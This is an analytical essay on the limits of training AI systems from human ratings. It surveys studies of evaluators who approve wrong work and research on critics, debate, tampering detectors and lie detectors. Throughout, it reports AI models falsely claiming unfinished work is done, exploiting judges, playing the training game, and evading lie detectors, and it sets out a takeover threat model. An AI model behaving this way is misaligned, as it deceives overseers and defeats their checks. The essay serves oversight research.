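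A smaller gap in scores is less serious than it sounds when labels are swapped at random. If raters prefer one answer 60% of the time and 20% of the labels are then swapped, the recorded preference falls to 56% and the gap shrinks from 0.405 to 0.241, but the same answer still comes out ahead. With plenty of data, a developer could restore the original effect by lowering β from 0.1 to about 0.06.

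Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of comparison. When Wu swapped every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small reward model reversed its preference in 40% of test cases, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Raters are most likely to be unsure about close comparisons, but uncertainty alone would make only some of their labels wrong. For all of them to be wrong, raters would need a shared reason to prefer the worse answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user.

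### Agents that report unfinished work as done

People who use coding or research agents often read only the final report. The booking assistant trained on simulated customers learned to claim success after the booking tool had failed, and deployed agents sometimes make similar claims. Developers usually count these claims together with other kinds of misreporting. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's replies misrepresented its reasoning or actions in conversations representative of ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. Those figures cover far more than agents' reports, and both models are now more than a year old.

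A coding agent's false report of success looks the same whatever caused it. Developers train these agents largely on automatic checks, such as unit tests, as well as on ratings. If a broken program passes a weak test, the agent may report success in good faith, so far as an agent can have good faith. It may also lose track of a long task and report a step as done when it had only planned it.

An agent can learn to claim success after failing even when the checks used in its training are accurate. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 1,000 tasks, keeps the 700 runs that pass every test, and trains the agent to imitate them. Nearly all of those runs will end with a truthful statement that the work is complete. The agent may learn to repeat that statement even when it fails, although no person rated its reports. Human ratings could teach the same habit if evaluators prefer a confident summary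 to an admission that two tests still fail.

A developer could test whether human ratings lead an agent to make false claims by training two copies on the same tasks and automatic checks, and adding ratings of the final report for only one. If that copy made more false claims, the ratings would be the cause. Without such a comparison, the rate of false reports can help users judge how far to trust an agent, but it provides little evidence about the effect of human feedback.

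## Tests of ways to help the evaluator

The white lines in the robot's scene, the belief model for the installer and the hindsight ratings in the simulated shop each addressed one kind of misjudgement. Researchers have also tested more general aids, such as an AI that criticises answers or a detector that reads a model's internal activations. This research is called scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check.

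An aid that helps evaluators judge ordinary outputs can still fail in training. Once it influences the ratings, training favours whatever the aided evaluator approves, including outputs whose faults the aid misses. A strict test would therefore optimise outputs for the aided evaluator's approval and then check how many are actually good. Most of the experiments below did not do this.

### AI-written criticism

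Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People then had unlimited time to look for flaws, either alone or with eight AI-written criticisms on the screen. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and they gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

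People who see eight criticisms might accept bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them. The writers of these summaries considered about the same share of the evaluators' own criticisms valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). This is good evidence that criticism can reduce judgement errors, although the aided evaluators still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

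The model that wrote the criticisms could also simply say whether an answer was flawed. Saunders and colleagues compared the two abilities and found no clear sign that larger models were better at explaining the flaws they could detect. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their criticisms.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained on human ratings of its criticisms. Raters can't easily judge a criticism if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so contractors first planted subtle bugs and described them. They could then check which criticisms mentioned a planted bug.

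CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate criticisms for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

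reward-model score + k × (number of passages criticised).

Raising k produced longer criticisms, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. Nobody knew which setting would be best for collecting training data. When people edited the critic's comments, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's originals but more than criticisms people wrote alone.

The team also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the criticism, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. Some reviewers may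 also have believed a false criticism. Still, it is plausible that many faulty answers entered the training data rated as flawless.

Neither team trained a system on the aided ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but they acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases. For example, if a critic always misses one type of security fault, its users will tend to approve programs with that fault, and training can make such programs more common.

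### Debate about a story the judge cannot read

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it on an observation error, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used in their reading study.

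Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text of the story. For comparison, the team used "consultancy", in which a single AI argued for one answer while someone questioned it. The consultant defended the right answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
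| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no opponent. In a debate, both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the right answer gained more, probably because the story contained better quotations to support it.

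This is a partial test against optimisation, because the team selected arguments for their power to win approval. But choosing the best of 16 attempts is a limited search, and reinforcement learning can make a policy produce arguments that it would hardly ever have produced in 16 attempts.

The result also depends heavily on the verified quotations, which gave judges a selective but reliable view of the text they could not see. Khan and colleagues note that without these quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. When human judges still chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

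### Human judges and stronger debaters

Later studies examined whether debate also helps when the judge already has an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, and about half the participants began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations, so the experiments mainly tested judgement errors.

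People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among those who read a consultancy instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. The groups' final accuracy differed by 8.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.6 points if the groups had 92 and 80 people, sizes that fit the published percentages. The evidence that people improved on their first answers after a debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate beats consultancy.

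The 57.6% accuracy is also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. The questions and participants differed, but the gap fits the view that debate works best when the judge can rely on verified evidence.

Carro and colleagues then combined individual answers by majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Majority voting can lower accuracy when most people are wrong, but the debate had made the right answer more common. Group discussion of the debate did not add to the gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant.

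Debaters can also exploit the way people think. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used a cognitive bias to win over human judges, who sided with them in 119 of 188 cases (63%). In eight other cases, the judge relied on inconsistencies in a story, and only two of the eight chose the debater who used the bias. Eight cases are too few to establish that looking for inconsistencies protects people. Judges who alluded to a bias sided with the debater who used it about as often as judges who mentioned no flaw, so noticing a bias didn't seem to help.

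Real evaluators often know that the system is usually right, which adds a further difficulty. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model, an early version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. In the first study, with 192 people, reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. Both those who had this guidance and those who didn't became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

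An evaluator who always agreed with this model would be right 75% of the time, which many aided judges would struggle to match. But they would also approve every mistake, so their ratings could not train the model to make fewer. For supervision, the most important measure is how often people reject the quarter of answers that are wrong, which overall accuracy can hide.

### Training against a judge who hears both sides

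Unlike Carro and colleagues, other teams have trained debaters to win, mostly with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues did this in addition to their baseline experiment, in which accuracy rose and then fell as a model trained on a weaker judge's approval. In the debates, a player called Alice proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, a second player called Bob criticised it, and Alice replied before the judge decided. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with training on an AI judge's approval alone.

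Debate can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. In another 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues summarise, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also uses debate to produce rewards, cites a comparison of oversight methods in which debate did best at a fixed difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

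These experiments come close to the strict test of debate, because the policy trained on verdicts that the debate had influenced. They address errors made by AI judges, so it is uncertain how well the benefit would carry over to people, who have biases that an AI judge may not share.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Judgement errors can also become more common when the reward is accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

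The reward explains why this could happen. It paid for any text that helped the model reach the right answer, whether or not a person could follow it. For example, the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Suppose that each way gives the right answer 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is then right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. The model gains almost ten percentage points, but the person has three solutions to check in the same 45 seconds. Apart from a small drift penalty, nothing in the training discouraged clumsy or cryptic wording.

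Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could recognise as correct. The larger model, the prover, played two roles. In its "helpful" role it had to write correct and convincing solutions, and in its "sneaky" role it had to write convincing solutions that were wrong. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The most successful version of the reward was

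- v if v is positive and the solution is right or wrong as the role requires,
- −v if v is positive and it is not,
- −1 if v is zero or negative.

A wrong solution with v = 0.8 therefore earned 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it could learn to recognise tricks that worked before.

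Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people could judge them more quickly and reliably. By the end, people could check them about as well as the solutions the model wrote before training, and many more were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

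The method addresses judgement errors by making the work easier to judge. It also reduces reward-model errors by making the verifier harder to exploit. To test the verifier's resistance, the team trained new provers solely to fool it. Verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Attackers could still fool verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power until the fourth round.

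The evidence about people is less direct. No prover was trained on human verdicts, so the sneaky solutions were optimised to fool a small model rather than a person. In a pilot study, people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but Kirchner and colleagues think the study may have been flawed. The method also needs problems with known answers, which evaluators lack in many of the cases where they most need help.

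### The diamond vault as computer code

Clearer writing can't reveal a fact that appears nowhere in the output, so researchers have looked for such facts inside the model. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test whether a detector can tell a real success from one that only fools the measurements. Mistaking a fake success for a real one in this way is an observation error. One of the datasets recreates the diamond vault as a short computer program.

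The vault is a list that at first contains a diamond. Lines of code representing a protector and a robber then change it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one case, the protector alters the vault so that it reports the right shine and prints a diamond. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three readings are good although the diamond is gone.

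Roger and colleagues divided the cases into a trusted and an untrusted set. The 5,000 trusted cases used only simple actions that couldn't produce good readings without a diamond. The 20,000 untrusted cases also used more complicated actions. Of these cases, 10% were fakes, with entirely good readings but no diamond, and another 40% had good readings and a real diamond. Someone training a detector knew all the readings but not which of the untrusted cases with good readings had a real diamond.

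The researchers trained a language model to predict the readings from the code, hoping that it would work out whether the diamond was there in order to do so. They then trained probes on the model's activations. A probe can fit the trusted cases by learning either the readings or the diamond's presence, so these cases don't determine which one it learns. The same ambiguity exists between the two reporters in the original thought experiment.

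One method tries to break the tie by removing information about the readings. As a simplified example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if all the readings are good, the second is 1 if the diamond is there, and otherwise they are 0. A real success is then (1, 1) and a fake is (1, 0). If a fifth of the untrusted successes are fake, as in the dataset, their average is (1, 0.8). Suppose the cases with bad readings average (0, 0). The difference between the averages is the direction d = (1, 0.8), and the method removes it from every set of activations z:

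z − [(z · d) / (d · d)] × d.

A real success becomes (−0.10, 0.12), a fake becomes (0.39, −0.49), and a trusted failure stays at (0, 0). A probe trained to separate the trusted successes from the trusted failures will place the fakes on the same side as the failures, and even further from the successes. This works only if a real model represents the diamond's presence in a similarly simple way.

Another method uses cases where tampering partly failed. If the shine reading is good and the hardness reading is bad, something has probably interfered with the measurements. Researchers can train a probe to recognise these cases, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

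Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a random real success above a random fake. They also trained a detector on the true answers to set an upper limit. In the vault, four methods beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's main text, these methods fell well short of the upper limit, but its summary table shows them close to it.

The methods did less well on two other datasets. One contains stories in which an AI either earns a required profit or plans to deceive an auditor, for example with a fake bank website. The best detector learned from inconsistent measurements but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on trusted cases tended to rate fakes above real successes. The other dataset contains computer programs, some of which passed their tests but were wrong, and no method substantially narrowed the gap on it. It most resembles a problem that developers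 already have, although it was less realistic because the model could see the test cases.

Roger and colleagues wrote the vault's tampering actions themselves, and no AI in the study learned to get past a detector. Their results therefore show how well detectors recognise fakes prepared in advance. An AI trained on the detector's verdicts might find other fakes.

### Models that give wrong answers on cue

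Researchers can test such detectors more directly on a model they have trained to be unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) studied models that give systematically wrong answers when a marker appears in the prompt. The models answer correctly without the marker, so they evidently can find the right answer. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover correct answers from the models' activations even when the written answers were wrong.

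This is evidence that a model can compute a correct answer without reporting it. Recovering that answer would help with observation errors, where people can't check the facts themselves, and with judgement errors, where they lack the skill to find the answer. But these models gave wrong answers because researchers had trained them to do so on cue. A probe failed on Wen and colleagues' programming model, so the success may not carry over to other models.

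In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then measured how well another AI could guess each model's secret using various techniques.

The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without reading its activations. This could lead the model to reveal what it denied when asked directly, so a denial in one kind of conversation is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The models had learned to deny the knowledge, but the study's summary doesn't describe any training against the techniques used to extract it.

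### Lie detectors in training

A developer could also use a lie detector to help decide which answers the model should learn to prefer. If the detector flags a false answer that evaluators would approve, the developer can mark it down during training. This could correct both observation and judgement errors, because the detector uses information from the model that evaluators don't have. But training then favours false answers that the detector misses.

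*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that a model trained with a lie detector may learn to tell the truth, or it may go on lying in ways that escape the detector. Most other aids have not been tested this strictly for whether a model learns to evade them.

The formula for the drift penalty β shows how small differences in training could lead to such different results. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are honest at the start, 49.9% are lies that the detector catches, and 0.1% are lies that it misses. In this invented example, the detector catches 99.8% of lies. Honest answers score 0, detected lies score −1, and undetected lies score 0.405, which was the polished wrong answer's advantage in the earlier worked example.

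With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an undetected lie against an honest answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. The detector makes the model much more honest in this case, cutting lies from 50% of answers to about 10%. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and undetected lies make up about 87% of answers. A higher β, which penalises drift more strongly, therefore makes the model more honest here, as would a detector that missed fewer lies. The training method could also matter, because a model that learns only from a fixed collection of answers containing no undetected lies is never directly rewarded for one.

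No lie detector is likely to catch every lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines how its detector responded to different answers to one question. The detector's output depended strongly on whether an answer was true, and it worked on answers unlike those it was trained on. But it also relied partly on incidental features, and the researchers wrote an answer by hand that misled it. They analysed only this one example, which they chose themselves, so the analysis can't show how common such answers are.

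In the invented example, detected lies almost disappear at both settings of β. A developer who watched only the number of alarms would see the same success with both models, although one is mostly honest and the other lies in most of its answers. To tell them apart, the developer would need questions with known answers or another check not used in training.

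## Whether the cases show a limit of learning from human feedback

Someone can accept that better cameras, more time and AI-written criticism all help evaluators, and still think that RLHF must fail on hard enough work. The argument for such a limit has four premises:

1. Training rewards what evaluators approve.
2. On some tasks, evaluators approve work that is wrong.
3. Optimisation finds these mistakes and makes them more common.
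4. As AI systems outgrow their evaluators, the mistakes become more frequent and harder to notice.

If all four claims are true, then beyond some level of ability, more training on human approval makes a system's work look better without making it better, and evaluators can't tell the difference. Without the claim about growth, it follows only that RLHF goes wrong on some tasks, and developers could find and fix those failures one at a time.

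The premise that training rewards approval is true almost by definition, except where the reward model makes errors or developers add automatic checks. The cases differ in how well they support the other premises.

| Case | Evaluators approve wrong work | Training makes this more common | The problem grows with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot hand | Yes, by the developers' account | Yes, by the developers' account | Untested |
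| Software installer | Assumed | Proved for an idealised learner | Untested |
| Diamond vault | Assumed | Argued on paper | Assumed |
| Reading questions | Measured in people | Yes, but with most of the text missing | Untested |
| Computer programs | Measured in ten people | Yes, with a hand-written reward | Untested |
| Shopping assistant | Measured in people | Yes, with simulated customers | Untested |
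| Withdrawn GPT-4o update | Probable | Probable, among other causes | Untested |
| Mathematics with an AI judge | Measured in the AI judge | Yes, after an initial improvement | Some support |

There is little evidence on whether the problem grows as the gap in ability between an AI and its evaluator widens. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy began to fall sooner when the judge was weaker, which is some evidence that a wider gap makes things worse, but the judges were AI models. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in debates, where AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Whether the problem grows may therefore depend on how the evaluator gets information, as well as on the gap in ability.

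*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a measure that people can use to improve a system until "further optimization is ineffective or harmful". The mathematics experiment fits this description, because accuracy rose before it fell. The argument that optimisation does harm applies only where some wrong output wins more approval than the best right one.

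### Why the gap might widen

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) bases the claim about growth on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick count shows whether the help worked. Easily measured goals already have an advantage in human institutions, and Christiano expects machine learning to increase it because a machine can search through far more strategies than people can.

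Christiano accepts that people will repair faulty measures "for a while" by noticing problems and adding restrictions. He predicts that this work will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People would then hand it over to systems that they also select by measurable results, and there may be no clear moment when everyone realises that things have gone wrong. The argument for a limit depends on this prediction, but he offers no data for it.

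Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how the problem could grow inside one system. She imagines a model that understands its own training, including the psychology of its raters. Whenever the raters are wrong, the model scores higher by predicting their verdict than by being honest. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, it would have scored better by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

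She argues that better raters would not remove the incentive, because the model would then get more reward by exploiting whatever those raters still miss. Honesty can match deception only if training includes no situation from which the model could learn that deception gets more reward. Even then, the two strategies would get the same reward, like the two reporters in the diamond vault.

The drift penalty used earlier can show how much a few such situations matter. Suppose an honest strategy and an approval-seeking one give the same answer to 99.5% of prompts. On the other 0.5%, the approval-seeking answer scores 0.405 more, and the model starts out equally likely to follow either strategy. With β = 0.1, the best policy still favours approval-seeking by about 58 to 1, because the penalty, like the extra reward, applies only where the answers differ. But the training pressure toward approval-seeking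 is only a hundredth as strong as it would be if the strategies differed on half the prompts, so a real training run might end long before that pressure had much effect.

The case closest to Cotra's imagined model is the assistant that learned to encourage the harmful plans of the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Training can evidently teach a model to exploit rare opportunities, but this assistant needed only the clues in its prompt, whereas Cotra's model knows that people are training it and plans accordingly.

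Cotra's argument also explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training of this general kind is enough to produce models that can do frontier science, and that companies take only the most obvious safety measures. She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but she doesn't claim that they do. She concedes that a model slightly manipulating its ratings in a laboratory would not in itself threaten humanity's existence, since students do much the same to teachers and advertisers to customers. She worries about how models using the same strategy would behave once people had less control.

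The most hostile assessment of RLHF comes from Wentworth (2022), who calls it "uniquely terrible" among approaches to alignment in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and Wentworth argues that RLHF disrupts this process by making the remaining problems less visible.

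A commenter on the post objected that RLHF fixes some problems while hiding others, so the two effects must be weighed against each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with 80 faults that evaluators notice and 20 that they miss. Training fixes 50 of the visible faults and turns the other 30 into hidden ones. The total falls from 100 to 50, but the number of hidden faults rises from 20 to 50. The model is now more harmful only if a hidden fault does more than about 2.7 times (80/30) as much damage as a visible one. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

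Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway, so research on RLHF adds little. That is relevant to how researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show that RLHF does more harm than good. His essay also uses the robot hand as an example of the argument, although its developers noticed and corrected that fault.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) divides the problems with RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could solve a tractable problem by doing RLHF better, but they would need another method to avoid or compensate for a fundamental one. The paper treats evaluators' limited time and restricted view as tractable. The fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge and people's tendency to be misled. By this division, the robot hand is a tractable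 case, and the diamond vault is closer to a fundamental one because the deception may rely on something no person understands.

### Why evaluators might keep up

Jan Leike, who helped develop the 2017 method, disputes the idea that evaluators must fall behind. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a reader can often follow a proof they could not have found. He also aims only to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Evaluators would then need to judge research proposals, but not everything a much more powerful system might do.

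Judging work is not always easier than doing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. These exceptions came up in Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike claims that judging is easier than doing in academic research, including alignment research.

The mathematics experiment gives this view some support, because training on the AI judge's approval made the other model more accurate than the judge, at least for a time.

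However, judging proposals can be easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound proposal and only 1% of unsound ones. If one proposal in ten is sound, about 92% of the accepted proposals are sound. If only one in a thousand is sound, the figure falls to about 9%, even though the reviewer is just as accurate. The reviewer's error rate therefore has to be low compared with the share of proposals that are sound, and on very hard problems that share may be tiny.

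Optimisation can make the figure worse by producing unsound proposals that this particular reviewer tends to accept. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a critic objects that rewarding research strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. Another participant replies that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research. Both points are fair, because the argument shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is.

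Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give a different reason for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that AI is easier to shape than people are. A parent can only praise or punish a child, while a developer can adjust every number in a network, repeat the same test a thousand times and examine the internal activations. These are real advantages, and parents have no equivalent of repeated testing.

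But a developer with precise control over a network still has to know which behaviour to reinforce. Pope's advice, as quoted in a reader's comment on his essay *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". The people who rated the robot hand would have agreed, but they rewarded a bad action because they thought it was good. Belrose and Pope's argument is most relevant where developers can use their access to a network to find out what evaluators missed. Tests of such methods have had mixed results.

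Other optimists rely on gradual progress. *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that if abilities improve smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever its training lacked. The essay acknowledges that this argument could fail for self-improving AI, especially with no human involved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, still judges most current language models "pretty well aligned". A comment on the post proposes using these models to monitor the next generation.

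Trusted AI systems could do much of the repair work, which could answer Christiano's worry that it will become too complicated for people. But this depends on people having correctly judged the first generation of systems to be trustworthy. If they base that judgement only on how the models appear to behave, an error could carry over to the next generation. Tests with known answers and examinations of a model's internal workings would make the judgement more reliable.

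### Were the exploits found and repaired?

A simpler reply to the argument for a limit is that people found and repaired the known exploits. OpenAI added white lines to the robot's scene and withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. The Princeton team improved its shopping assistants by giving evaluators hindsight. On this view, people will probably find and repair later exploits too.

The repairs have had limited success. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, their assistant stopped claiming false bookings but began talking users out of booking. Even when feedback was given with hindsight, simulated customers did barely better than if they had bought nothing. No training method has clearly solved the diamond vault problem.

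People can repair only the exploits they notice, which also creates a selection effect. In most of the laboratory cases, the researchers had the right answer and the evaluators didn't. The programming study had unit tests, and the simulated shop had a product list. A developer training a model to give pension advice has no equivalent way to check its answers.

A perfect repair rate shows that people can fix the exploits they notice, but it doesn't show what share of exploits they notice. Suppose people notice 90 of 100 exploits on tasks with known answers, but only 10 of 100 on tasks without them. If they repair every exploit they notice, the published record will contain 100 exploits and 100 repairs. Another 100 exploits remain, 90 of them on tasks without known answers, but the record would look the same if 1,000 remained.

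Wentworth gives leaded petrol as a historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and ordinary laboratory tests would not have revealed that it was harmful. People discovered the harm only after decades of large-scale use.

The way cases are selected also distorts the evidence for a limit. Researchers who study exploits choose tasks likely to produce them, and they have less reason to publish training runs where nothing went wrong. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training goes wrong, and could overstate or understate it.

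Developers can learn something about what evaluators miss by planting faults and counting how many the evaluators find, as Saunders and colleagues did. They could also borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 exploits in a model and a second team, working independently, finds 15, of which 5 are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's exploits. If it also found a quarter of all exploits, the total is 15 / 0.25 = 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain.

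The estimate assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. If some are so well hidden that both teams are bound to miss them, the true number is higher than the estimate. Those exploits matter most to the argument for a limit, so the method can show that unnoticed exploits exist but not that there are few.

### Where ratings are evidence of a fact

The argument assumes that there is a correct answer independent of what people approve of. Of Coyne's three roles for annotators, this assumption best fits the role of supplying evidence, because an annotator can be wrong about whether a booking succeeded. A panel with the authority to decide a chatbot's tone can't be wrong about the right tone, though training might still implement its wishes poorly.

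In the remaining role, annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases. Coyne places InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions, in this group. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rating is wrong in this role if the researchers would have disagreed with it, and they can check a sample themselves.

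But designers often want their annotators to judge a matter of fact. Coyne notes that a designer may prefer to follow some objective standard, in which case developers should choose annotators for their ability to judge by it. The designers of the grasping robot wanted it to grasp the ball, whatever the video showed. If they had seen only the misleading video, they might have agreed perfectly with their raters about which clips to approve, even though both groups were wrong.

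For the same reason, agreement among raters is weak protection against outputs that only look right. Coyne describes agreement as a suitable check when raters are judging facts, because it suggests that they are converging on a real standard. But they may all be making the same mistake, especially if they all see the same partial view.

Many rating tasks give annotators more than one of these roles. Under InstructGPT's instructions, annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such wording leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. The argument for a limit applies clearly to truthfulness, but only partly to helpfulness, which also depends on what the user likes.

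Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing each one's process to suit its role. A developer could then ask ordinary users about tone, and use experts or automatic tests to judge correctness. This would stop a pleasant tone from making up for a factual error in a single overall score. Tone could still distort the ratings of correctness, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed many errors in assertive answers even when asked specifically about facts.

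### How much training still depends on human ratings

In 2026, Coyne described RLHF, which relies on human ratings, as the dominant alignment technique. He also described training on AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the answers, as a major new trend. In early studies, AI feedback did about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks, and it is much cheaper. In Constitutional AI, one version of this approach, designers write a set of principles and a language model applies them to outputs.

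Calling RLHF dominant doesn't show how much of a leading model's training depends on human ratings. Developers also train models on automatic checks, which may account for much of an agent's behaviour. Counting human labels wouldn't measure this dependence either, because a few labels can determine the reward for the rest of training, as they did in the 2017 robotics experiments.

If an AI judge replaces the human raters, the system learns to produce output the judge rates highly, and the rest of the argument still applies, as the mathematics experiment showed. Coyne suggests that a model applying written principles draws on intuitions in the text it learned from. Much of that text comes from people, so an AI judge may share some common human mistakes.

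AI judges could still reduce errors caused by haste, because they can read a whole passage every time and run many tests cheaply. But this doesn't help when the decisive fact is missing from their input. An AI judge given only the installer's log would have to guess what the absence of a message meant, just as a person would.

### What the cases add to the smiley-face arguments

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody had built. The later cases support Yudkowsky's suspicion that an objective learned from human reactions may reward signs of success rather than success itself. They also weaken Hibbard's hope that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn what people mean. The robot's evaluators agreed that it was grasping the ball when it wasn't, and training reinforced the behaviour that misled them.

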